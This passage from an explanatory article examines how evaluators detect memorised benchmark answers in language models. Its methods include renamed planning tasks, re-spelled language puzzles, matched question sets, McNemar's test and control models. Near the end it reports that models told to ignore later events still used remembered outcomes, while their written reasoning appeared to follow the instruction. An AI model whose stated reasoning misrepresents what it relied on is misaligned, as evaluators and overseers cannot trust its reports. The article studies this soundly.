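In the first three rows, a model can still be marked correct for recalling 19 if it recognises the pencil question behind the new words or has linked the numbers 4, 6 and 5 with 19. Evaluators therefore often change the numbers too. When the answer is a word or a list of moves, the mapping also changes that answer, so the recalled one is wrong without any further edit.

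Preserving the relations in a question may require changing its wording. "How many are left?" works for pencils, but a broken test tube may still be in its rack, so the question in that variant has to be "How many are intact?"

### A known solution under a new story

The idea comes from the psychology of analogy. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a problem about a patient with a tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

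Some participants had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down one road. He splits it into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The same idea solves the tumour problem, but many people who had read the story didn't use it until the experimenters suggested that the story might help.

An evaluator relies on the same weakness, hoping that a model won't connect the new story with its stored answer. But a model that has learned a general method may also fail to apply it to the new story, for reasons unrelated to memorisation. As a control based on Gick and Holyoak's hint, the evaluator can tell the model which familiar kind of problem the variant resembles and see whether its score recovers. If the original question has leaked, though, the hint may also help the model recall the answer.

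### Planning with the words replaced

Researchers have tested domain transfer most thoroughly on planning. In a Blocksworld task, a solver must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. A program can check any proposed plan by carrying it out. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its words replaced, originally with real but misleading ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses a similar set and compares it with one Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023.

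In early tests, language models struggled even with simple planning tasks that used their normal names, and they failed almost completely with new names. Many researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns and could not plan.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless tokens. The model produced valid plans for 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the problems, respectively. Renaming did not change the length of each problem's shortest solution. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring levels could be chance, but the overall drop from 27 solved problems to 16 is less likely to be.

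The model failed by writing malformed actions or moves that the rules did not allow, but it never refused to answer. Debnath and colleagues also counted a plan as wrong if it used an action name that was not in the renamed task. A model that found the right moves but used the original name "stack" would therefore fail. A model may similarly revert to ordinary arithmetic when a rule is changed.

Newer models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and then replaced every name with a random string. The tasks were much harder than the usual tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld instead of at most five. The table shows how many tasks each system solved. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that does not use the meanings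 of names.

| System | All 360 tasks, normal names | All 360 tasks, random names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, normal names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
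| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

When the names changed, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names. The early conclusion that models cannot plan without familiar words no longer holds for the strongest models.

The losses are also poor evidence of memorised answers, because Corrêa and colleagues generated the tasks for their study and the models are very unlikely to have stored the solutions under either set of names. GPT-5's 26% loss must come mainly from something else, such as solution methods that it associates with the usual words or the difficulty of keeping track of random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might have reduced its losses further.

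### Re-spelling a language

Language puzzles have to be disguised differently, because the solver has to reason about the words themselves. A typical linguistics olympiad puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the grammar from them and translates new sentences. The puzzle contains everything the solver needs, but a model that already knows the language can translate without working out the grammar.

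LingOly-TOO, a benchmark that Khouja and colleagues released in 2025, re-spells languages to prevent memorised answers. Its problems come from LingOly, a set drawn from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. According to *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, most of these problems concern extinct languages or languages with very little written material, but some concern better-known ones such as Italian. Experts designed systematic replacements of letters and sounds that make the language look new without changing the logic of the solution.

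In a simplified example in Italian, g becomes b, b becomes p, t becomes d, l and r swap, m becomes n, and the vowels a, e, i, o and u become e, i, o, u and a.

| Meaning | Italian | Re-spelled |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cats | gatto, gatti | beddu, beddo |
| book, books | libro, libri | roplu, roplo |
| wall, walls | muro, ? | nalu, ? |

Anyone who knows Italian can write "muri" without looking at the first two rows. In the re-spelled version, the solver has to notice that a final "u" becomes "o" in the plural, which gives "nalo". Unlike moving the pencil question to a laboratory, re-spelling the words changes the answer, so "muri" is now wrong.

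A random shuffle of letters would not always preserve the reasoning. The Turkish plural ending is "-ler" after some vowels and "-lar" after others, depending on where in the mouth the speaker forms the vowel. If a re-spelling mixes the two groups of vowels, a solver can't use this rule and has to learn a list of exceptions. The benchmark therefore needs linguists as well as a program.

*Think Fast* states that the re-spelling removes any benefit from earlier memorisation. That may be too strong, because the English translations remain, and a capable model might notice that "beddu" and "beddo" follow exactly the same pattern as "gatto" and "gatti" and decode the rest. *Think Fast* also gives every re-spelled version the same estimated human solving time as the original, which assumes that re-spelling makes the puzzle no harder.

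As another check, *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes individual examples from such puzzles and records which questions depend on them. If a model still answers a question correctly without an example that the question depends on, it has either guessed or used knowledge from outside the puzzle.

### Science with the names removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a small experiment of October 2026 that applied renaming to scientific judgement. The researchers gave an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival explanations and asked it to pick the "reinterpretation" in each, meaning the explanation that changes how scientists understand the existing theory. Three pairs came from the history of science, such as dark energy against the proposal that grey dust made distant supernovae look faint. The researchers constructed the other two pairs as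 controls.

The model received each pair 12 times in each of three conditions: with the usual names, with every identifier renamed, and with the figures for how well each explanation fits the data also withheld. Guessing would give 50%.

| Episode | Trials per condition | Named (%) | Renamed (%) | Renamed, fit figures withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 12 | 67 | 42 | 50 |
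| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 12 | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two constructed pairs | 24 | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five | 60 | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The paper concludes that, on these five episodes, the model behaved as if it were recalling history rather than judging the explanations. Withholding the fit figures made little difference, so the model apparently did not use them.

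The details support a weaker conclusion. The two constructed pairs have no historical answer to recall, yet accuracy fell further on them than on any historical pair. The model got 83% of the constructed trials right with names, so the names must have helped in some way other than recall. It got only 6 of 24 right without names, which is worse than guessing, so the renamed wording may have led it to the wrong explanation. Overall accuracy without names was close to guessing, at 48%, only because a perfect score on relativity offset these errors. Excluding relativity, accuracy fell from 83% with names to 35% without them.

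The 60 trials are 12 repeats of five questions, so they provide less evidence than 60 different questions would. The paper reports *p* = 0.03 for the difference between the named and renamed versions, and does not claim that the difference holds beyond these episodes. The experiment can show that this model's choices depended heavily on names, but not how much of that dependence was due to memory or whether a larger model would do the same.

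### When the model recognises the disguised case

Relativity stayed at 100% in every condition because the expression (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup> is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model could therefore still use what it had read about Einstein. This kind of disguise fails in the opposite way, by leaving the memorised answer available.

Financial studies have the same problem. To test whether a model can predict share prices from old news, researchers often replace the company's name with a label such as "Company A", because the model's training data may include what happened next. But if Company A unveils its first mobile phone in January 2007, the model could still identify it as Apple. Removing the product and the date would hide the company better, but would also remove much of the information that an investor needs. Evaluators face this trade-off whenever the details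 that identify a case are also needed to answer the question.

Simulations of human behaviour show how often models recognise what such set-ups are testing. Social scientists have begun to run classic experiments on groups of language models, for example on whether people follow a majority. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, took the instructions from 34 such studies and asked five models what each study was testing. A model had to name the phenomenon and explain how it works, and human annotators judged the replies. The models succeeded in 47.6% of cases, and often recognised classic experiments better than the human annotators did. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a disguise will work just by reading it.

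Results can change when a model recognises an experiment. One of the studies concerned balance theory, which holds that relations among three people tend towards stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original set-up, the models reached balanced patterns 60.7% of the time, and some cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory in their reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues redesigned the experiment, the figure fell to 34.4%.

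However, besides hiding the theory, the redesign gave the models different personalities and made them infer from a conversation how the other two regarded each other, which they had previously been told. When Zhou and colleagues made the changes separately, the one meant to hide the theory had the largest effect. But that change also removed the information about the other two, so part of the fall may come from models misjudging how those two regarded each other.

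Academic papers are hard to disguise for a similar reason. *Reconstruction*, a benchmark published by Chen, Fei and colleagues in August 2026, gave models the reference list of a published paper and asked for five guesses at the paper's main idea. The list contained only works published before the paper, each labelled with an anonymous number such as "ref-001". But the models could still read the titles and abstracts of those works, and a model trained on the paper may recognise the combination. Chen and colleagues say that their precautions stop the prompt from revealing the idea but can't remove what a model has already stored.

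They therefore compared papers by date. Across 643 papers in six fields, no individual model matched the real idea with more than 15.0% of its guesses in any field. A procedure in which four models reviewed and ranked one another's guesses reached an average of 36.0%. On the 236 papers that first became public after every tested model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), the same procedure reached 31.1%. No model could have memorised those papers, so recognition can't explain most of the result. The 4.9-point difference could come from memory, or the later papers could have been harder to guess.

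### Asking the model to name the source

A recognition check tests a disguise directly: the evaluator shows the model the variant, without the test question, and asks where it comes from. Jiang and Ferraro (2026) did this in *Beyond Math* with 200 excerpts from 40 television series, films and novels. They tested the original text and versions with three kinds of replacement names. For Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory*, these were placeholders (P0 and P1), other English names (Andrew and Sally), and Chinese names (Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang). The table shows how often each model named the right source, in per cent.

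| Names in the excerpt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Placeholders | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Same culture | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| Different culture | 40 | 24 | 32 |

Replacing the names made the excerpts much harder to recognise, but GPT-4o could still identify two in five even with the best disguise, because plot, setting and manner of speech were often enough.

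Jiang and Ferraro then used the replacement names in six tests of story understanding. With the new names, GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying which character was speaking fell from 78.2% to 32.0%, but its accuracy at answering questions about dialogue from *Friends* fell only from 44.3% to 38.6%. Identifying the speaker depends heavily on knowledge of the series, whereas the dialogue contains more of what a model needs to answer the questions.

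They also checked whether the new names made the tests harder for people. Human accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, which they took as evidence that the models' scores fell because of memorisation. But two of the three participants had never seen the series, so replacing the original names took little information away from them. A better comparison would use people who know the series well, since names may also help them reason about the characters.

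Asking the model to name the source has limits. A model might answer "*Friends*" for any conversation between flatmates, so the evaluator should include excerpts from obscure or invented series and count how often it gives the same reply. A model may also use a memorised answer without being able to name its source. Being asked also prompts the model to search for a source, which it might not have done during the test.

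Reading the model's reasoning from the actual test avoids this last problem. Corrêa and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the renamed planning tasks. The model consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, and never identified the other four. With random names, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Both groups fell by seven tasks, so recognising a domain gave the model no visible advantage. This fits the fact that the tasks were new, so the model could recall the kind of puzzle but not the solution.

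Recognition matters more when questions have leaked, and evaluators can report scores for recognised and unrecognised cases separately. Suppose a model identifies 40 of 100 disguised cases and answers 90% of those correctly, but only 50% of the other 60. Its overall score of 66% overstates how well it can do without recognising the case. The 50% is a better estimate, although it may be too low, because the unrecognised cases could also be more obscure and difficult.

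Evaluators can also run the check before the test. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o read their redesigned instructions and discarded any from which the model could infer the theory. If renaming isn't enough, the evaluator can also change the form of the problem. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) maps Blocksworld to a problem about paths through a star-shaped network, which removes the blocks.

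### What else a transfer changes

Even a transfer that preserves every relation can change how hard a question is, because familiar words remind the solver of the formal rules. In Blocksworld, "stack" suggests that one block ends up on top of another, but a solver who reads "xqv7k" instead has to look up the rule each time. Using ordinary but unrelated words can reduce this burden, though they may mislead the model, as "attack" could in the original Mystery Blocksworld.

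Renaming can also make a question harder through tokenisation. A common word is often a single token, while a random string usually splits into several, so the renamed question is longer and the model has to copy every token of each new name exactly. One wrong token invalidates an otherwise correct plan. Choosing new names with about the same number of tokens as the old ones avoids most of this effect.

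Renaming things in a question can block useful subject knowledge as well as memorised answers. Suppose a question based on a published case describes a patient's symptoms and asks for the likely cause. If the evaluator renames the drugs and organs, the model can no longer recall the case, but it also can't use what it knows about medicine. The variant then tests whether the model can reason from the stated facts alone, which is not what a doctor does. Changing only the patient, the hospital and the incidental details would let the model use its medical knowledge, but it may still recognise the case.

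A new setting can also bring in knowledge that the original question did not involve. If the pencils become ice cubes on a warm day, a careful solver may wonder how many have melted. The version with Omar's pencils avoids this problem, but it is much easier to recognise as the original question.

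## What a lower score on altered questions shows

Models often score lower on altered questions than on the originals, and evaluators often take the difference as a measure of memorisation. Their argument has four steps:

1. The variants test the same ability as the originals.
2. The variants are no harder.
3. The model trained on the originals but not on the variants.
4. The fall in its score therefore shows how far it relied on memorised answers.

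Each step is open to an objection, and each objection has a control, though not always a complete one.

| Step | Objection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | A small change can call for a different method or different knowledge | Solve both versions by hand and compare the steps |
| No harder | New numbers, names or formats can make a question harder for everyone | Give both versions to people and to a control model |
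| Variants unseen | The model may have trained on similar variants or on their template | Write variants on a new pattern after the knowledge cutoff, and keep them private |
| The fall shows memorisation | Chance, or a habit unrelated to the test, can also lower a score | Test the paired results, and count how often the model gives the original answer |

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues that changing the numbers in a problem changes its mathematical constraints. If Mira shares 24 pencils equally among 4 friends, each gets 6. With 5 friends, 4 pencils are left over, and the solver has to decide what to do with them.

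A change of format can lower scores a great deal even when the question stays the same. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Some of that drop may have occurred because models could no longer rely on memorised options, but producing a diagnosis is also harder than picking one from a list.

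New questions can also be harder by accident. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a knowledge cutoff of July 2024 on AIME competition problems. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the newer ones, and it correctly answered every 2025 problem on which it finished. The paper concludes that the newer problems were harder or less like the training data, and that the score did not drop because the model could no longer recall memorised answers.

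The paper reports a trace of memorisation in the unfinished problems, because the model got 6.6% of the older ones right and none of the newer ones. But only 19 of the 2025 problems were unfinished, and a model with a 6.6% success rate would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time.

### Counting losses and gains

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 original questions correctly and 160 of the variants. The results for each pair might look like this:

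| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The model lost 30 questions and gained 10. If the alteration made no difference, a changed result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 40 changes would split into about 20 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

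(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.002), so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The approximate 95% interval for the fall is 4 to 16 percentage points.

The same 10-point fall would be stronger evidence if the model had lost 20 questions and gained none (a statistic of 20), and weaker if it had lost 40 and gained 20 (6.7). Readers can't see this difference if the evaluator publishes only the two totals.

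*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) uses the test to compare models with and without step-by-step reasoning, since both versions of a model answer the same prompts. Only two of its nine comparisons remain significant after a correction for the greater risk of a false positive when making several comparisons. An evaluator who compares many models on altered questions needs the same correction.

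Some studies count the questions a model newly gets wrong after an alteration but not those it newly gets right. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes names or number formats in 677 GSM8K questions and records a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. The model in the example flips on 15% of the questions, although its score falls by only 10 points. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) counts changes in both directions by sorting questions into "broke", "fixed" and "stayed".

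The choice of questions, like the use of consistent accuracy, can make ordinary inconsistency look like memorisation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edits only questions that a model has answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts. This suits its purpose of testing whether the model repeats the original answer after one number has changed, but it would bias a comparison of scores.

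### Subtracting a control model's fall

McNemar's test can show that a drop in score is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't separate memorisation from added difficulty. To do that, the evaluator needs a control model believed not to have seen the original questions. If the control falls from 75% to 70% on the same 200 pairs, 5 points of the tested model's 10-point drop may reflect added difficulty, and the other 5 may reflect memorisation.

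The remaining 5 points are much less certain than the original 10. If the control lost 25 questions and gained 15, and the two models' results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for those 5 points runs from about −4 to 14. The tested model clearly did worse on the variants than on the originals, but 200 questions are too few to show that its score fell further than the control's. With the same rates of loss and gain, the evaluator would need about 600 questions.

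Subtraction also assumes that harder questions cost both models the same number of points, though they start from different scores. Other assumptions are just as reasonable and give different answers:

| Effect of the added difficulty | Expected fall in the tested model | Fall left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Both models lose the same number of points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Both lose the same share of their correct answers (1 in 15) | 6 points | 4 points |
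| The ratio of right to wrong answers shrinks by the same factor | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

In the last row, the control's ratio of right to wrong answers falls from 3 to 2.33. The same proportional fall takes the tested model's ratio from 9 to 7, and its score from 90% to 87.5%.

The problem is worst when scores are near 100%. A model that can work out 98% of the questions gains at most 2 points from memorised answers. Extra difficulty may also barely lower such a model's score while lowering a weaker control's score a lot, in which case subtracting the control's drop hides real memorisation. The best control is therefore a clean model of about the same ability, which is hard to find for the strongest models.

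### New questions that match the old

An evaluator can write new questions of the same kind instead of altering leaked ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of similar length, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of these, chosen so that the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K.

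Zhang and colleagues then tested how closely the new problems matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate GSM8K's influence, also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because they solve few of these problems.

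The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The scores of the leading models of 2024 fell little or not at all. Even Phi-2, which scored 6% lower, still solved more than half of the new problems.

To find out whether leaked questions explained the drops in score, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their published training data included a few GSM8K questions. A mathematics model based on Mistral dropped a long way, although it assigned the test set a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without leaking its questions, by collecting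 similar training problems or by releasing whichever version scores best. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also says that the GSM1k gaps do not rule out every explanation other than contamination.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set stricter conditions for a matched set, which they call a retro-holdout. They accept one only if four tests fail to distinguish it from the original:

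- Models released before the benchmark find both sets about equally hard.
- A classifier trained on examples from both can't tell them apart.
- People can't pick out the new questions.
- The questions in each set resemble one another in meaning to the same degree.

They built such a set for the "Misconceptions" category of TruthfulQA. They left out the questions that TruthfulQA's makers had kept because GPT-3 got them wrong, since repeating that selection would require the same version of GPT-3. Some of the 20 models they tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher.

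Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard. The margins on the old models' difficulty gaps were as wide as 8 points, so the tests could have missed a difference of several points. The size of the gap also didn't match the signs of memorisation. In an earlier study by other researchers, Mistral 7B reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly in 15% of TruthfulQA questions, GPT-4 in 12% and GPT-3.5 in 10%, yet their gaps were 8.5, 11.1 and 13.1 points respectively. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support using the gap to measure how much a model has memorised. The set is also out of date, because Haimes and colleagues vouch for it only with models whose knowledge cutoff is before January 2024.

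### Predicting a score from other models

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) allows the original benchmark and the comparison set to differ in difficulty. It runs a group of reference models on both, ranks the scores on each, and pairs the scores at each rank. A smooth curve fitted to these pairs then predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the comparison set.

Dekoninck and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 60% on the comparison set and 72% on the original. The curve predicts a score of only 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the comparison score from the original score would give 12 points, which is too low because the original is much harder than the comparison set. To see how often chance could explain the result, they repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and the questions.

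Using newly generated questions as the comparison set, the method detected 98% of 61 models that had been deliberately trained on half of a benchmark, either in its original wording or rephrased. Its estimates also closely followed the difference between each model's scores on the trained and untrained halves (*r*² = 0.94). The clear exceptions were three models whose perfect scores on the trained half limited the difference that could be measured.

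The method's results depend on the comparison set. With paraphrased questions, it detected no inflation in any of the 20 reference models. With new questions, it detected inflation of about 8 points in Mistral 7B's GSM8K score. Compared with its score on a different benchmark, MathQA, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared 36 points too high. But MathQA required an immediate multiple-choice answer, whereas GSM8K let the model write out its working, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference in format explains the result.

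Contaminated reference models also shift the curve, so the method measures only how much more inflated a model's score is than those of the reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that doesn't carry over to similar questions, whatever its cause. A positive result therefore shows that a score is unreliable, but not that the model has stored the answers.

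### An assumption that remains unverified

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. One is that a model will do much better on a dataset it has seen than on a similar, altered one it hasn't. Every comparison that treats a lower score on altered questions as a sign of memorisation relies on this assumption. To use it, an evaluator must be able to alter every question so that the new dataset is both similar and unseen.

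Fu and colleagues concluded from their own tests and earlier research that six of the eight assumptions can fail. They classed the one about altered questions as unverified, because its specific requirements made it hard to test. They also noted that researchers use the method for whole datasets, so it doesn't identify which questions a model has seen.

Sun and colleagues' later results on MMLU, where rewording removed little of the effect of contamination, suggest that this assumption can fail as well.

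### Why equal scores do not rule out memorisation

A model may do equally well on both versions because it has trained on similar variants, or on the template used to generate them. For example, when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, its scores on both halves rose equally, so comparing the halves would show no inflation. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 2 points on the trained half and 7 on the untrained half, so the comparison would make the inflation look negative. The test of ConStat has the same problem, because it used the difference between trained and untrained halves as the true inflation.

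Equal scores can also mean that the model has stored the answers but doesn't need them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of falling on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned only this model's training data, and more likely that the model could solve the new problems anyway. In that case the original score is a fair measure of ability, even if the questions leaked into the training data.

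The totals can also stay the same while many individual results change. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. The pencil question would become "Mira buys 4 boxes of pencils, gives away 5 and has 19 left. How many were in each box?", with the answer 6. Several of the 20 open-weight models they tested scored about the same on both versions of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, because they newly failed about as many problems as they newly solved.

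Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain this, and suggest that shared training data and memorised answers may be among the causes. But related models also share strengths and weaknesses, so the pattern isn't enough to show that memorisation caused the failures.

Reversing the problems didn't lower scores on every set. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on problems from AIME 2024, but Gemma 3 27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on those from AIME 2025. On the 2025 set, 14 of the 20 models did better on the reversed version. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gains partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. The reversed problems may also have been easier, since their answers are numbers taken from the original text, which are often small and easy to guess. If so, this could have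 hidden the effect of models no longer being able to recall the answers.

### Fixing the changes before scoring

In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues proposed a procedure for reporting such comparisons. Before scoring a model, the evaluator chooses a family of changes that preserve the ability being tested, such as new names, new numbers or irrelevant clauses. The evaluator then reports the scores on the original and altered questions, with an interval for each. Angulo and colleagues treat a gap larger than chance could explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on familiar patterns, and a smaller gap as no evidence. They set no threshold for contamination.

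The order matters because an evaluator who tries many changes and reports only the largest fall in score will often report a fall that occurred by chance. With 20 independent tests of changes that have no effect, the probability that at least one gives *p* < 0.05 is 64%.

The worked example needs only a few more columns to include the losses, gains and control (95% intervals in brackets):

| Model | Originals | Variants | Lost | Gained | Fall in points |
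|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 90% (85 to 93) | 80% (74 to 85) | 30 | 10 | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Control | 75% (69 to 80) | 70% (63 to 76) | 25 | 15 | 5 (−1 to 11) |

The paired interval in the last column shows that the tested model's score fell, even though the intervals for its two scores meet at 85%. An evaluator who has changed the answers can also report in how many of the 30 losses the model gave the original answer.

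### Frontier models in 2026

Recent studies of frontier models find clear signs of memorised material, but they don't compare the models' scores on original questions and matched variants against a clean control. So they are better evidence of whether memorisation persists than of how many points it adds.

*FrontierOR* (2026) asks models to design algorithms for large optimisation problems taken from published papers. The researchers rewrote the problems to hide their sources, then checked whether the models still recalled the papers. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recalling 103 papers (57.2%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next highest, 30. When the researchers removed every task that any model appeared to remember, some middle-ranked models changed places but the leaders stayed the same. Stable rankings don't rule out inflated scores, since memory could help all the leaders. But even on the tasks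 a model seemed to remember, it produced a workable solution at most 80% of the time.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that their high scores don't depend mainly on recall. Nananukul and Kejriwal accept that the test is indirect, because a model can infer a question from distinctive options, and failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that the model never saw it.

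In biology, *AssayBench* (2026) found that performance dropped on its newest experiments. For Gemini 3 Pro, how often the work had been cited largely explained the apparent effect of an experiment's age. This is consistent with memorisation, since training data probably contain more discussion of highly cited work. But frontier models kept their lead over other models on the newest experiments, so memorisation is unlikely to be their only advantage.

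*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, measured more contamination in newer frontier models than in older ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a contamination score of about 90% and answered 94.85% of one set of legal questions correctly. GPT-4.1 had a contamination score of about 30% and answered 85.66% of the same set correctly. Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and generally stronger, so the comparison can't show how much of its 9-point lead came from contamination.

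## Telling or forcing a model not to use what it remembers

Altering a question helps little when its answer is a past event. An evaluator testing how well a model forecasts past elections can't change who won them. The alternative is to try to stop the model from using what it remembers, either by telling it not to or by interfering with how it selects words.

### Why evaluators ask about the past

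The safest way to test forecasting is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, sometimes for months or years. Answers to questions about past events can be scored immediately. Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, has a large archive of questions whose outcomes are now known.

A model's training data may have included those outcomes, however, unless the event came after its knowledge cutoff. The usable period therefore runs from the cutoff to the day of the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this period is shrinking, because cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and developers bring out new models sooner. The period is even shorter for an evaluator who compares several models, since every event must come after the latest of their cutoffs.

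In simulated ignorance, the evaluator tells the model to answer as if it did not know something it learned in training, for example by using only knowledge from before 2023. If this works, the model should do no better on questions whose outcomes it may have seen than on equally hard questions whose outcomes it can't have seen. Evaluators could then use the archive of past questions again.

### Nine models told to forget

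In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 201 had resolved before the models' earliest cutoff (April 2024), and about 276 after their latest (January 2025). Three of the models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models.

Each model answered under four prompts. For two of them, it had to give a probability straight away, and for the other two it had to write out its reasoning first. In each pair, one prompt set no date limit and the other included an instruction to use only what was known before 1 January 2023.

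Li and colleagues measured the forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

*B* = (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The gap is the average score on the newer questions minus the average on the older ones. It should be about zero if the model ignores what it knows and the two sets are equally hard.

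The date limit removed 48% of the gap overall. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models store heavily reported events, such as elections, more firmly.

With the limit in place, the gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models. Asking for written reasoning first made it slightly wider, at 0.067 and 0.097. (The paper says that reasoning narrows the gap, but its figures show this only for the prompts without a date limit.)

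Even so, the models' written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction. GPT-4o checked it for references to later events and found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether the model used a remembered outcome.

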